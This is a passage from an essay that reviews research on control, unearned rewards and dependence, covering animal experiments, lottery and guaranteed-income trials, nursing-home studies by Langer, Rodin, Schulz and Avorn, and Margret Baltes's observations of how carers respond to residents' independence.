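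This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that lack of control is harmful in itself, because someone who hears "correct" after every answer will probably believe that she has worked out the problem. The feedback didn't depend on her answers, but she had no way of noticing, because she never saw an answer she knew to be wrong being rewarded. A woman whose breakfast arrives while she is still in bed can't mistakenly think that she brought it about. Job also points out that a person who works for the word "right" may want the approval, or may only want to avoid hearing "wrong". Experiments with feedback therefore do not separate good events from bad ones as cleanly as experiments with food and shock.

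Later studies had conflicting results, according to the review in Lamb (1982), *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*. Griffith (1977) gave two groups the same feedback, half "correct" and half "incorrect" regardless of their answers, then told one group that it had done well overall and the other that it had done badly. Both groups did worse at anagrams. Nadelman (1978) rewarded nine- and ten-year-olds either every time or at random, and found no effect on the next task. Seybert and colleagues had children copy patterns with blocks and gave them poker chips they could exchange for toys. The children who got chips regardless of how they did were worse at pencil mazes.

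Lamb used the same method with 96 students in Kansas. They copied patterns with blocks and received either praise or chips exchangeable for prizes such as free food and cinema passes. Each student then went to a different room, where a different experimenter gave them a substitution task with letters and numbers. The students believed they were in two separate studies, so Lamb could test whether any effect carried over from one to the other, which Hiroto and Seligman had not done.

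Students who had earned their rewards made an average of 56 errors on the second task, the same as students who had skipped the first. Those rewarded every time made 68, and those rewarded at random half the time made 71. These differences are moderate, at half to two thirds of a standard deviation, and praise had about the same effect as prizes. But Lamb had made half of the 16 patterns impossible to copy, so that students with unearned rewards would notice that the rewards had nothing to do with their work. A student who hears "excellent" about a pattern she couldn't finish has still failed to finish it, and the extra errors may come from that failure, which Benson had already found to be harmful.

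### Control from the start of life

Most of the animals in these experiments had free food for a few days or weeks. In two other experiments, both using yoked partners, young animals grew up with or without control over good things.

Joffe, Rawson and Mulick (1973), in *Control of Their Environment Reduces Emotionality in Rats*, raised some rats in cages where pressing levers brought food and water and changed the lighting. Other rats got the same food, water and lighting changes at the same times, whatever they did. The experimenters later put each rat in an open arena, which rats find frightening. The rats that had grown up with control explored more and defecated less, and defecation is a common sign of fear in rats.

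Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, ran a similar experiment with infant rhesus monkeys living in small groups. Some groups could operate levers and other devices to get food, water and treats, while their yoked partners received the same items regardless of what they did. The monkeys with control got used to a mechanical toy monster sooner, explored an unfamiliar playroom more readily, and coped more actively during parts of a separation from their companions.

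Both experiments concern fear and exploration, not whether an animal will act to help itself. But an animal too frightened to explore has fewer chances to learn what it can do, and the rats and monkeys without control were not deprived of anything. As with the dogs, control may have made one group bolder, or its absence may have made the other more timid. Which of these happened may not matter much to someone deciding how to raise a child, but it matters a great deal for an adult who moves into a home where others do everything after 70 years of having control, because she may already have the protection that the young animals got from their levers.

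### Animals that work for food they could have free

Many hungry animals work for food even when the same food is freely available, a behaviour psychologists call contrafreeloading. Glen Jensen described it in 1963 in an experiment with about 200 rats. He first let them earn different numbers of pellets by pressing a bar, then gave them a choice between the bar and a dish of the same pellets. Many rats kept pressing, and those that had earned more pellets before the choice got a larger share of their food from the bar.

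Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons as well as rats would work for food they could get without working. The pigeons pecked a disc for grain while identical grain was freely available. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be its own reward. If that were true of people, good care would be much less of a threat, since a person with everything provided would still do things for their own sake.

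The effect has limits, and several of them weaken that hope. Carder and Berkowitz reported in 1970 that rats preferred earned food when it took a press or two but not when each pellet took ten. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus reviewed the research in 1997 and concluded that animals work less for food they could have free when they are very hungry or the work is hard. They suggested that the animals work partly to gain information, so that if the dish is empty one day, they will know whether the bar still works. The effect also varies by species. When Delgado and colleagues offered 17 pet cats a food puzzle and a tray of the same food, the cats ate far more from the tray.

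The animal's surroundings also matter. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, raised eight rats in either bare or enriched cages for 39 days, then moved them to boxes where they could take free pellets or press a lever for them. The rats from bare cages quickly learned to press and preferred it to taking free pellets for the 25 or 30 days of the experiment. The rats from enriched cages never learned to press. The sample is small, but the result hints that rats may press levers because they have nothing better to do. If so, contrafreeloading has more to do with relieving boredom than with liking work, and it might disappear if a carer also provided all the entertainment.

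### Learned industriousness

Robert Eisenberger, a psychologist who had studied the effects of unearned approval on children in the 1970s, proposed a theory of how the opposite of learned laziness could develop. Effort normally feels unpleasant. But if reward repeatedly follows hard work, he argued in *Learned Industriousness* (1992), the feeling of effort takes on some of the reward's value, as the sound of a tin opener becomes attractive to a cat. Effort then feels less unpleasant, and because it feels much the same in every kind of work, the person will try harder at quite different tasks.

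In a 1983 experiment, Eisenberger and Masterson gave students either hard or easy problems, then a set of anagrams on which they could cheat. Many of the anagrams had no solution. Students who had worked on the hard problems cheated less. Clay and colleagues tested the theory more strictly in *Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor* (2022). They paid some of 121 people according to how much effort they put into a memory task, judged from heart measurements, and paid the others amounts unrelated to effort. Everyone then chose how difficult their arithmetic problems would be, knowing they could earn no more money. Those who had been paid for effort chose harder problems. Five online experiments with 1,457 people gave broadly the same result.

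Industriousness in this sense depends on how much work a reward takes, not only on whether the reward is contingent on what one does. A resident who gets her breakfast by pressing a bell has as much control over it as one who cooks, but she does hardly any work. Eisenberger's theory predicts that the cook will be more willing to make an effort at other things. Clay and colleagues tested their subjects only minutes after the training, so these experiments don't show whether a lifelong habit of effort would weaken after a year of getting breakfast by pressing a bell.

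### Lottery winners and people given cash

Money is the only good thing that large numbers of people have received regardless of what they did, under conditions close to an experiment. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed winners of a Massachusetts lottery that paid prizes in yearly instalments. Winners earned about 11 cents less from work for each dollar they received. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell at once by about 1 per cent of the prize, or 10,000 kronor for a prize of a million, and stayed lower. Using American tax records, Golosov and colleagues (2024) estimated a much larger fall in earnings, about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. Even so, most winners of ordinary prizes kept working.

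Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. This agrees with Abramson and colleagues' claim that someone who receives $1,000 a month from a trust fund might grow passive about money without becoming depressed.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A thousand of them, chosen by lot, received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The people with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and 2 percentage points fewer of them were in the labour force. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most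 of the time they gained on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and only the younger ones showed any sign of studying more. In a companion paper, Miller and colleagues found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the benefit had gone by the second.

A smaller German trial found less effect on work. From 2021, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, much like the comparison group.

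Working an hour less because one can afford to is a sensible choice and not a sign of helplessness. If unconditional payments caused helplessness, people should still work less after the money stops, when the incentive to work is as strong as before. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, which supplemented families' incomes for three or five years. Price and Song (2018) traced the participants four decades later and found that, after the payments ended, the adults had earned an average of $1,800 a year less than adults in the comparison group. Most of the gap arose between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests earlier retirement more than a lost will to work, and the children showed no effect. The payments also shrank as a family's earnings rose, so the experiment is weaker evidence about non-contingent reward than the newer trials will be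 if researchers follow the recipients for as long.

Cash also leaves its recipient a lot to do. The payment arrives whatever she does, but she still has to decide what to eat, shop for it, compare prices, carry the food home and cook it, and she will run short if she spends the month's money in a week. $1,000 a month doesn't pay for a household in Texas, so she probably needs a job as well. A big lottery prize removes the need for a job, but the winner still has to do everything else or hire people to do it. Full care from a family, an institution or an all-capable AI could take over the shopping, the cooking and even the decisions, and no cash trial has tested that. Among large groups of people, nursing home residents have come closest to living that way.

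## Nursing-home experiments on control and help, 1964–1982

In the mid-1960s, while Seligman and Maier were working with dogs at the University of Pennsylvania, clinicians elsewhere in Philadelphia were discussing old people who had lost more function than their physical or mental condition could explain. The psychologist Robert Kahn called this excess disability in comments from a conference on mentally impaired old people, published in 1965. For example, a stroke that paralyses a woman's right arm explains why she can't cut up her meat, but not why she has stopped lifting a cup with her left hand.

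### Finding and treating excess disability

Elaine Brody, a social worker at the Philadelphia Geriatric Center, tried to treat the problem with her colleagues Kleban, Lawton and Silverman, and they described the results in *Excess Disabilities of Mentally Impaired Aged* (1971). Specialists from several professions examined each resident and listed the things she seemed able to do but wasn't doing. Some residents then had a year of treatment aimed at the items on their lists, while others had the home's usual care. The treated residents improved more on those items, but Brody and colleagues reported in a 1974 follow-up that the gains had largely disappeared after the treatment stopped.

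Excess disability is easier to prove by treating it successfully than by measuring it, because nobody can work out from a diagnosis exactly how well someone should be able to dress. The specialists' lists were therefore informed guesses. If a resident improved, the guess was right, but if she didn't, either she had never been able to do more or the treatment was poor.

The same person can manage well in one place and badly in another. In *The Mentally Impaired Aged* (1975), Edelson described a floor of 43 residents at the Jewish Home for the Aged in Toronto, all with severe mental impairment and aged 85 on average. The staff who ran group activities found many of them cooperative and involved. The nursing aides who washed and dressed them in the morning found them stubborn and difficult, and the two groups of staff seemed to be describing different people. Edelson concluded that physical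 condition alone could not explain why the residents functioned so unevenly.

Some of the causes had nothing to do with learning. Drugs that calmed residents also made them too drowsy to take part in activities, and staff tied some people into their chairs to prevent falls. Staff also blamed brain damage for behaviour that had a simpler cause. A deeply religious woman, whom Edelson calls Mrs Shore, screamed bawdy songs whenever she had a bath. She was ashamed to be naked in front of the male orderlies who lifted her. Once the staff kept her covered, the screaming stopped for good. Edelson's team chose to run a demonstration project, which they could change as they went along, so it had no comparison group. The case still shows that the staff were wrong about the cause, because covering Mrs Shore would not have stopped the screaming if brain damage had caused it.

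Poor memory may also be partly excess disability. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues at Yale found that old people remembered more when they received small gifts for remembering, or when the researchers tried to get to know them. These people may have been remembering less than they could because they had little reason to remember more. The magazine makes the stronger claim that the experiments reversed memory loss.

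Lane, Wodchis and colleagues (2017), in *Disability in long-term care residents explained by prevalent geriatric syndromes*, attributed residents' disability to common conditions of old age rather than to characteristics of the homes. This is a good reason not to assume that most dependent residents could do far more under different management. However, a comparison between homes can only detect the effects of things that vary between them. If nearly every home washes people who could wash themselves, the resulting disability will appear to come from the residents' own conditions.

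### Two floors in Connecticut

Langer and her Yale colleague Judith Rodin suspected that a large part of the residents' decline came from living in a place where they had almost nothing to decide. They tested this in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, and reported the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They picked two floors with similar residents, 47 on the fourth floor and 44 on the second, and decided at random which floor would get which treatment.

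The home's administrator called a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that many of them didn't realise how much influence they had over their lives there. The administrator said they should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and should speak up if they disliked something. They could choose a plant to look after or decline one, and could choose whether to see a film and on which of two nights. On the second floor, the administrator said that the staff wanted to make the residents' rooms and lives as pleasant as possible. Each resident received a plant that the nurses would water, and the staff would tell residents which night to see the film.

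Both floors got a friendly speech, a plant and a film. Residents of the fourth floor also got some real control, since their plants would die if they forgot them. But the floors differed mostly in what the administrator told residents about themselves. Fourth-floor residents already had much of the influence that their speech described, so the speech may have worked mainly by changing what they believed. Glass and Singer had shown that such a belief can matter, because having a button protected their students from the effects of noise even though they never pressed it.

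Langer and Rodin questioned the residents a week before the meetings and again three weeks after them. They also asked nurses to rate how alert, sociable and active each resident was. On a combined score from the nurses' ratings, 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents had improved, compared with 21 per cent on the second floor. Fourth-floor residents were also more likely to go to the film. Ten of them entered the researchers' competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one person from the second floor.

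Staff also rated the residents' happiness, which changed little. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, reports that average happiness on the fourth floor rose from 6.31 before the speech to 6.65 after it, while on the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the fourth-floor residents had started out 0.32 points happier, almost as much as they later gained. The entry also covers only 45 residents, about half of those on the two floors, and the other half may have reacted differently.

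### The deaths and the correction

Rodin and Langer returned 18 months later and published their findings in 1977. Nurses still rated the surviving fourth-floor residents as more active and sociable, and a doctor who reviewed their medical records rated them as healthier. The experiment became famous for the difference in deaths. Seven of the 47 fourth-floor residents (15 per cent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30 per cent). In the 18 months before the experiment, about 25 per cent of the home's residents had died.

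Rodin and Langer reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. If the speeches had no effect on survival, chance would produce a z-score that large only about once in 600 experiments. In 1978 they published a correction of a calculation error, which lowered the score to about 1.74. Chance would produce a score that large about once in 12 experiments, and they called for "a more cautious interpretation" of the deaths.

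In a post to a mailing list for psychology teachers, Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, recalculated the result from the numbers of deaths. A standard test gave much the same answer as the correction, and he doubted that the journal would have published the finding if it had had the right figure from the start. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the same numbers, of about 0.85 to 6.7. The figures are therefore consistent with a large benefit, a small one or none. If three of the second-floor deaths had happened on the fourth floor, each floor would have had ten.

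Few people noticed the correction. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, an article in the trade publication McKnight's, reports a count by the psychologist James Coyne, who found 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction. Langer had told that conference that residents tended to live longer if they were responsible for a plant. Four years before the McKnight's article, Harvard Magazine reported that nearly every introductory psychology course in the country taught the study.

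Langer and Rodin assigned treatments to floors, not to people, and had only one floor for each treatment. This is a more serious problem than the arithmetic, because any other difference between the floors could have caused the results. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, suggests more sunshine, cleaner rooms, kinder staff or fitter residents. A flu outbreak on one floor could also have affected the results. Choosing between two floors by a fair coin toss doesn't make them alike. More residents on each floor wouldn't have solved this, but ten floors for each treatment might have. The confidence interval for the deaths doesn't account for this uncertainty, so it is too narrow.

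The study had strengths. Langer and Rodin had a good reason to give everyone on a floor the same treatment, because neighbours would have talked to each other about it, and they chose floors that were similar. Stuart McKelvie, a psychologist who reread both papers for the discussion in which Green took part, found no serious errors of method and pointed out that the raters didn't know which treatment a resident had received. But it would have been hard to keep that from the nurses entirely if the residents on one floor were watering their own plants.

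Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, but the evidence shows only that chance could explain the result. Nobody knows whether the speech and the plant affected survival. The improvement in the first three weeks is better supported because it showed up in several measures, but that evidence also comes from only two floors.

Later experiments tested the same general idea on a similarly small scale. Banziger and Roush (1983) gave nursing-home residents a message about responsibility and bird feeders to look after, and reported gains in well-being. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message about control and choice and got real opportunities to use them, while 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. What the first group said afterwards about the control they'd had suggested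 that they had taken in the message. Neither experiment was large enough to show whether the intervention affected deaths.

### Visits that residents could schedule

Richard Schulz, another psychologist, avoided the problem with floors by randomly assigning individual people to treatments. He also noticed that control and predictability usually come together. Someone who decides when something will happen also knows when to expect it, so a benefit that seems to come from control might come from predictability.

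In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), Schulz divided about 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups. Students visited three of the groups for two months, and the fourth had no visits. People in the first group decided how often their student came and for how long. People in the second group had no say, but knew in advance when the student would come and how long the visit would last. Students visited the third group unannounced. Schulz matched the amount of visiting across these three groups, much as the dog experimenters had matched shocks.

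| Who decided on the visits | Did the resident know when to expect them? | Well-being after two months | Two to three and a half years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident | Yes | Better | Steep decline |
| The researchers | Yes | Better | Steep decline |
| The researchers | No | No better than without visits | Stable |
| Nobody visited | – | Comparison group | Stable |

Residents who chose the times of their visits and residents who only knew the times both ended up healthier, more hopeful and more active than those who had no visits. The first two groups did not clearly differ.

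The original helplessness theory does not easily explain this result, because residents who only knew the timetable had no control over the visits, yet they gained about as much as residents who set it. Knowing that someone will come on Thursday at three gives a resident something to look forward to and time to get ready, and she can relax for the rest of the week instead of listening for a knock. But with about ten people in each group, Schulz could easily have missed an extra benefit of control unless it was large.

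The unannounced student visits also provide a small test of whether people are harmed by good things that arrive whatever they do. These residents could neither control nor foresee the visits, but they did no worse than residents without visitors, though the company didn't seem to do them much good. If the visits had caused what the pigeon experimenters had called learned laziness, these residents would have been less active than those without visitors.

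### When the visits ended

Schulz and his colleague Barbara Hanusa traced the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment and reported the results in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978). They had staff rate each person's health and zest for life. The groups that had done well during the visits had declined sharply and lost all of the original benefit, while the two groups that had gained nothing had stayed about the same.

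The residents whose students had visited unannounced also lost their visitors, but they didn't decline. This suggests that losing company was not enough by itself to cause a decline. It doesn't rule out grief, because these residents may have been less attached to someone whose visits they could never expect.

Schulz and Hanusa looked for an answer in the new version of helplessness theory that Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale published the same year, in which it matters what people think causes their good or bad fortune. The fourth-floor residents in Connecticut had been told that they were capable of running their own lives, and nobody later told them otherwise. They kept their plants and went on making their choices. Schulz's residents could only credit their better life to a student and a timetable, both provided by the researchers. When the researchers left, the residents lost what had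 made them feel better and saw clearly that they couldn't keep it.

This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Nobody had asked the residents what they thought the cause was. The groups were very small at the start and shrank over three and a half years, and at the residents' age one serious illness can pull down the average of a group of ten. People who have recently improved also have further to fall, and some of the decline may just be a return to where they would have been anyway.

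The residents fared worse than the dog experiments would suggest. Dogs that had learned to escape shock in the box later resisted the effects of inescapable shock, so a period of control should have made the residents more resilient. Perhaps two months of arranging visits was too little, or too unlike the troubles that came afterwards. The dogs could also still escape over the barrier when they returned to the box, while the residents who had controlled their visits could never do so again.

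Anyone who gives a dependent person control over something should therefore plan for what happens when the arrangement ends. The risk is greatest when the control depends on something that others provide, such as a funded project, a particular member of staff or a machine on loan. Giving a resident a plant to look after is safer. The relapse in Brody's residents after their treatment stopped also suggests this risk, although they lost the gains from treatment and not control as such. These findings are a weak reason to refuse people control, but a better reason not to start something that will be taken away in two months, at least without telling people so and leaving them with a way to carry on.

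### Helping with a jigsaw puzzle

Langer and Rodin varied what residents could decide, and Schulz varied when visitors came. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), Jerry Avorn, a doctor at Harvard, and Langer instead varied how much help residents got with a task they could do themselves.

Experimenters gave 72 nursing-home residents a simple jigsaw puzzle, recorded how well each did, and then divided them at random into three groups. In practice sessions with the first group, the experimenter helped by showing residents where pieces went and putting some in. With the second group, the experimenter gave encouragement but left the residents to place the pieces. The third group was left alone. At the end, everyone did a puzzle without help.

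The residents who were helped did worst. They were slower and placed fewer pieces than at the beginning, while the residents who were only encouraged improved. Those who were helped also had less confidence in their ability and thought the puzzle was harder.

The helped residents could do less of the puzzle after being helped than they could a short time before. Lack of practice might explain why they failed to improve, since somebody else had done part of the puzzle for them, but it doesn't explain why they got worse. A little help doesn't make anyone's hands or eyesight deteriorate that fast, so they must have lost something like confidence, or the readiness to try a piece without waiting for a hint.

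That could happen in two main ways. One is through contingency. If the puzzle gets finished whether or not a resident looks for the next piece, looking makes little difference, and she may carry on as if that were still true after the helper has gone. The other is that she may take the help as a sign that she can't manage, since people don't usually help someone who can. The lower confidence fits the second explanation better, but a person who had got into the habit of waiting would also do badly on the test and might then lose confidence as a result.

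Langer and Benevento had already shown, in *Self-Induced Dependence* (1978), that people's performance can decline even when no one has helped them. They first gave people a task at which everyone succeeded. Then they had them work in pairs on a different task, calling one person the "boss" and the other the "assistant". When each person returned to the first task alone, the assistants did only about half as well as they had at the start, while the bosses showed no such decline.

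The assistants had only played a junior part for a few minutes, in a job unrelated to the one they were tested on. They hadn't failed or been exposed to anything they couldn't stop, so their ability shouldn't have changed. Langer and Benevento thought the title "assistant" led people to doubt an ability they had just shown. If so, the word "patient" might do the same to someone who moves into a nursing home, even before any carer has helped her.

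*When Practice Makes Imperfect* (Langer and Imber, 1979) found that being called an assistant can harm people's performance even on a task they know thoroughly. Langer and Imber had people practise a task a moderate amount, a lot or not at all before calling them assistants. Those with moderate practice still did well, but those who had practised until the task was automatic did badly, like those who had never practised. Langer and Imber suggested that someone who does a task automatically is no longer aware of the steps, and so has no evidence against the suggestion that she can't do it. Dressing, washing and eating are among the most automatic things an adult does. A woman who has buttoned her own clothes for 75 years may be unable to say how she does it, and may be easier to persuade that she no longer can.

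These experiments with roles used small groups and short tasks, and a 50% drop in performance after a few minutes with a humble title is suspiciously large. Psychologists have since found that many striking results from experiments of that size shrink or disappear when other laboratories repeat them with more people. It is credible that a label can sometimes lower performance, but how much and for how long are unknown.

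Avorn and Langer's result deserves more weight because they studied nursing-home residents, assigned them individually and varied the help itself. But each group had only about 24 people, the only task was a jigsaw, and the trial still doesn't seem to have been repeated on a large scale. It also doesn't show the effects of help that a person needs. A resident who can't lift her arm doesn't become disabled because someone lifts it for her, and encouragement won't enable her to dress herself.

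The helper in the experiment deliberately placed pieces that the residents could have placed themselves, to see what would happen. An experiment of this kind could not show whether real carers do the same, or how they respond when a resident manages by herself. Finding out required observers with stopwatches and coding sheets in bedrooms and dining rooms, and Margret Baltes had begun sending them in by the mid-1970s.

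## Margret Baltes's observations of carers and old people, 1975–1992

Before Baltes studied what carers do, she tested whether old people's dependence could be reversed. In *Independence training in nursing-home residents* (1976), Baltes and Zerbe changed the rewards so that residents received them for self-care, and residents resumed tasks they had given up. In another paper that year, they described getting one resident to feed herself again.

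An experiment on one or two people can be convincing if the behaviour comes and goes as the researcher gives and withholds the reward. But it can't show how many other residents would respond, or why the person stopped in the first place, since a reward may restore behaviour that was lost for another reason. To find out whether ordinary care encourages dependence, Baltes and her colleagues observed it for more than a decade, first in Pennsylvania and then in Berlin, where she worked at the Free University.

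### Coding care in ten-second steps

To develop a list of behaviours to look for, the observers first spent two days in an American nursing home. They wrote down what residents and staff did between seven in the morning and seven in the evening, noting the time, the place and the person's position. Baltes's group then sorted these notes into a few categories, using only behaviour that an observer could see or hear, according to Lukas's *Das Abhängigkeitsunterstützungskript im Pflegesetting* (2007), a German dissertation that reviews the whole programme. Most of the categories came in matching pairs, one for the resident and one for the other person, whom the group called the social partner.

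| What the resident does | Example | Matching response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent self-care | Washes herself, or says she wants to | Supports independence | Praises her for washing, or asks her to wash herself |
| Dependent self-care | Asks for help, accepts it, or refuses to wash herself | Supports dependence | Tells her to accept help, or scolds her for washing herself |
| Constructive activity | Reads, talks or watches television | Supports activity | Praises her for reading, or suggests it |
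| Passivity | Sits still and stares at the wall | Supports passivity | Tells her to be quiet, or praises her for taking a nap |

Observers used one code for a resident sleeping during the day and another for hitting people, spitting or throwing food. They recorded "no response" when a partner stayed within two metres of the resident without speaking to her or doing anything for her, and coded a partner who walked off as having left the situation.

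Dependent self-care in this scheme includes accepting help. When a resident lets a carer wash her, she is coded as dependent and the carer as supporting dependence. The two codes have to occur together in such cases, because a resident can accept help only if a carer gives it. This overlap accounts for some of the link the studies found between dependence and support for it. Carers' responses to independent behaviour are more informative, since a carer who sees a resident washing herself can praise her, say nothing or take over.

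Baltes's group observed residents in the morning, at midday and in the early evening, because residents had the most contact with other people then. In each period, an observer with a portable recorder watched a resident for three minutes, coding her and her partner in turn every ten seconds. If the resident kept doing the same thing for more than ten seconds and the partner did not react, the observer coded her again. The studies lasted between two weeks and six months, and some produced more than 20,000 coded events. The observers, who had trained from a manual, agreed well, always scoring at least 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

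The researchers picked residents at random, but left out anyone who was bedridden, badly disoriented or acutely ill. The residents they watched were 80 years old on average and had lived in the home for about three years, and about nine in ten were women. In her book *The many faces of dependency in old age*, Baltes (1996) considered them representative of most nursing-home residents in the United States and Germany in the 1980s. They were also the residents most likely to be able to wash and dress themselves.

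### Comparing a response with its base rate

Totals alone can't show whether carers respond differently to dependence and independence. In a made-up example, observers record 1,000 acts of self-care by residents, 200 dependent and 800 independent, and note what the carer does in the next ten seconds.

| What the resident did | Carer supports dependence | Carer supports independence | Carer does something else or nothing |
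|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dependent acts | 140 (70%) | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) |
| 800 independent acts | 160 (20%) | 56 (7%) | 584 (73%) |
| All 1,000 acts | 300 (30%) | 66 (6.6%) | 634 (63.4%) |

These carers support dependence after 30 per cent of all the residents' acts. They do so after 70 per cent of dependent acts but only 20 per cent of independent ones, so they do respond to the difference. Yet they give so little encouragement to anyone that a resident who has just done something for herself is still almost three times as likely to get help as encouragement.

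The contingency between acting dependently and getting help is 0.7 minus 0.2, or 0.5. If the carers had helped after 30 per cent of acts of either kind, they would have given the same amount of help, but the contingency would have been zero.

Researchers call this comparison lag sequential analysis. They can repeat it for later ten-second steps to see how long the link between two acts lasts. Lag 1 is the step straight after the resident's act, and lag 2 is the one after that. The analysis does not show that one act caused the other. For example, a carer coming in with a basin of warm water may cause both the resident's waiting and the washing that follows.

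### Three homes in Pennsylvania

In a 1980 study of one ward, Baltes and colleagues had four observers record morning care for an hour a day on 11 days. They watched 48 residents and the six staff who looked after them. About 66 per cent of what the residents did was independent self-care and 10 per cent was dependent. The staff made no response half of the time, supported dependence 30 per cent of the time and supported independence 11 per cent of the time. The residents did far more for themselves than the stereotype of the helpless old person suggests, and the carers mostly took no notice. But with only six carers, the habits of one or two of them could have produced much of this pattern.

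For *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980) observed 36 residents and 17 staff in another home over 23 days. They recorded 1,428 acts while staff were present, 865 of them by staff. Independent self-care was only 1.4 times as common as dependent self-care. Staff supported dependence almost four times as often as independence.

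This was the first study to use sequential analysis. A dependent act made support for dependence much more likely than usual, especially in the next ten seconds. An independent act made it less likely than usual, as in the invented example, but support for dependence was so common that even then it was about three times as likely as support for independence. Independent acts did make support for independence slightly more likely, but only for two steps, or about 20 seconds.

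Staff on the single ward mostly ignored residents' independence, while staff in the second home often stepped in and helped a resident who was already managing. The difference matters to the resident, because if a carer ignores her she can at least finish buttoning her blouse.

Neither study explained why residents kept looking after themselves when the staff gave them so little encouragement to do so. Perhaps other people were encouraging them. Baltes, Honn and colleagues therefore recorded everyone who dealt with the residents (*On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents*, 1983). They observed 40 residents for 14 days and repeated this twice, at three-month intervals. About half of the residents' interaction partners were carers and a third were fellow residents. Visitors were rare.

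The observers now also recorded leisure, so self-care made up a smaller share of the behaviour they recorded. About half of residents' behaviour was passive, a quarter was constructive activity, 19 per cent was independent self-care and 3 per cent was dependent self-care. Partners supported activity 37 per cent of the time, dependence 15 per cent and independence 3.5 per cent. They did not respond 37 per cent of the time and left another 7 per cent of the time.

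When residents relied on others for self-care, they reliably got support for their dependence. When they cared for themselves, the chance of support for either dependence or independence didn't change, so fellow residents and visitors weren't supplying the encouragement that staff withheld. Residents who read or chatted sometimes got a supportive response, while those who spat, threw food or sat staring at the wall generally got none.

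Baltes later named carers' regular support for dependence the dependency-support script, and their lack of response to independent self-care the independence-ignore script. She called them scripts because carers seemed to follow a standard routine rather than judge each case. The homes all officially aimed to correct dependence, or at least to keep residents independent for as long as possible.

The scripts explain less of the residents' inactivity than one might expect. In the 1983 study, dependent self-care, which other people rewarded with attention, made up 3 per cent of what residents did. Passivity made up about half, and hardly anyone responded to it, so attention was not what kept residents sitting still for so much of the day. Illness, drugs, boredom and the helplessness that Seligman and Maier described are all possible causes, but Baltes's observers could not tell them apart.

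### Who took the lead in Berlin

In 1986 Baltes and colleagues published an exact repeat of the 1983 study, done in a Berlin home. Half of what the residents did was constructive activity, twice the share in Pennsylvania, and only 21 per cent was passive. Their partners made no response 59 per cent of the time, and supported dependence and independence just under 3 per cent of the time each.

These totals are a poor measure of care, because fellow residents accounted for 85 per cent of the partners' behaviour and carers for only 5 per cent. It is not a resident's job to respond when another resident combs her hair. The carers supported independence or activity in half of the observations and dependence in 22 per cent. That looks better than the record of the staff in Pennsylvania, but that half includes chatting as well as praise for washing. The sequences were the same as before, with dependent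 self-care reliably bringing support for dependence.

The Berlin team also ran the analysis in reverse, looking at what residents did after each of their partners' actions. When partners supported dependence, residents usually behaved dependently. When partners supported independence or activity, residents usually went along with that too. When partners ignored them or left, residents mostly carried on with independent self-care or constructive activity.

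Carers seemed to be leading and residents following. To check this, Baltes, Kindermann and two colleagues gave each act a second code in a study published in 1987. Observers recorded whether a person was giving an instruction, announcing what she was about to do, going along with someone, refusing or making conversation. The researchers also added a Berlin home for chronically ill old people, where they expected more dependence.

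Over 80 per cent of the residents' dependent self-care was going along with someone. Residents seldom asked for or demanded help, and hardly ever said what they were about to do. Their partners supported both dependence and independence mainly by giving instructions, and residents tended to follow both kinds.

This makes it harder to see the dependent resident as someone who acts helpless to get attention. In most of the recorded cases, the carer had started the exchange. The carer says "Lift your arms", the resident lifts them, and the carer pulls off the resident's nightdress and gives the next instruction. Reinforcement may still play a part, but it would be strengthening cooperation, which a busy carer has good reason to welcome. Residents also complied when carers told them to do things for themselves, so carers might increase residents' independence simply by asking for it. Baltes's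 group later tested this idea in a training trial.

The finding that independence often followed a carer's departure is harder to interpret. Residents may have been able to do more than they did in company, and left the work to a carer who would do it anyway. But a carer may also leave because she can see that the resident is managing, or because she has done the difficult parts and left the easy ones. The coding also complicates the finding, since a resident who is alone can't accept help. Still, a resident who starts to comb her hair after the carer has gone is able to do it herself, which an observer who saw her only with the carer might not have known.

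The chronically ill residents were less independent and more often passive than those in the ordinary home. Their partners supported dependence somewhat more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The sequences were similar in both places. The team dropped the "no response" code for this study and, as Lukas points out, gave no reason, so we can't tell how often partners ignored independence. The team also didn't report how many of the partners were carers.

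### How self-care survived without encouragement

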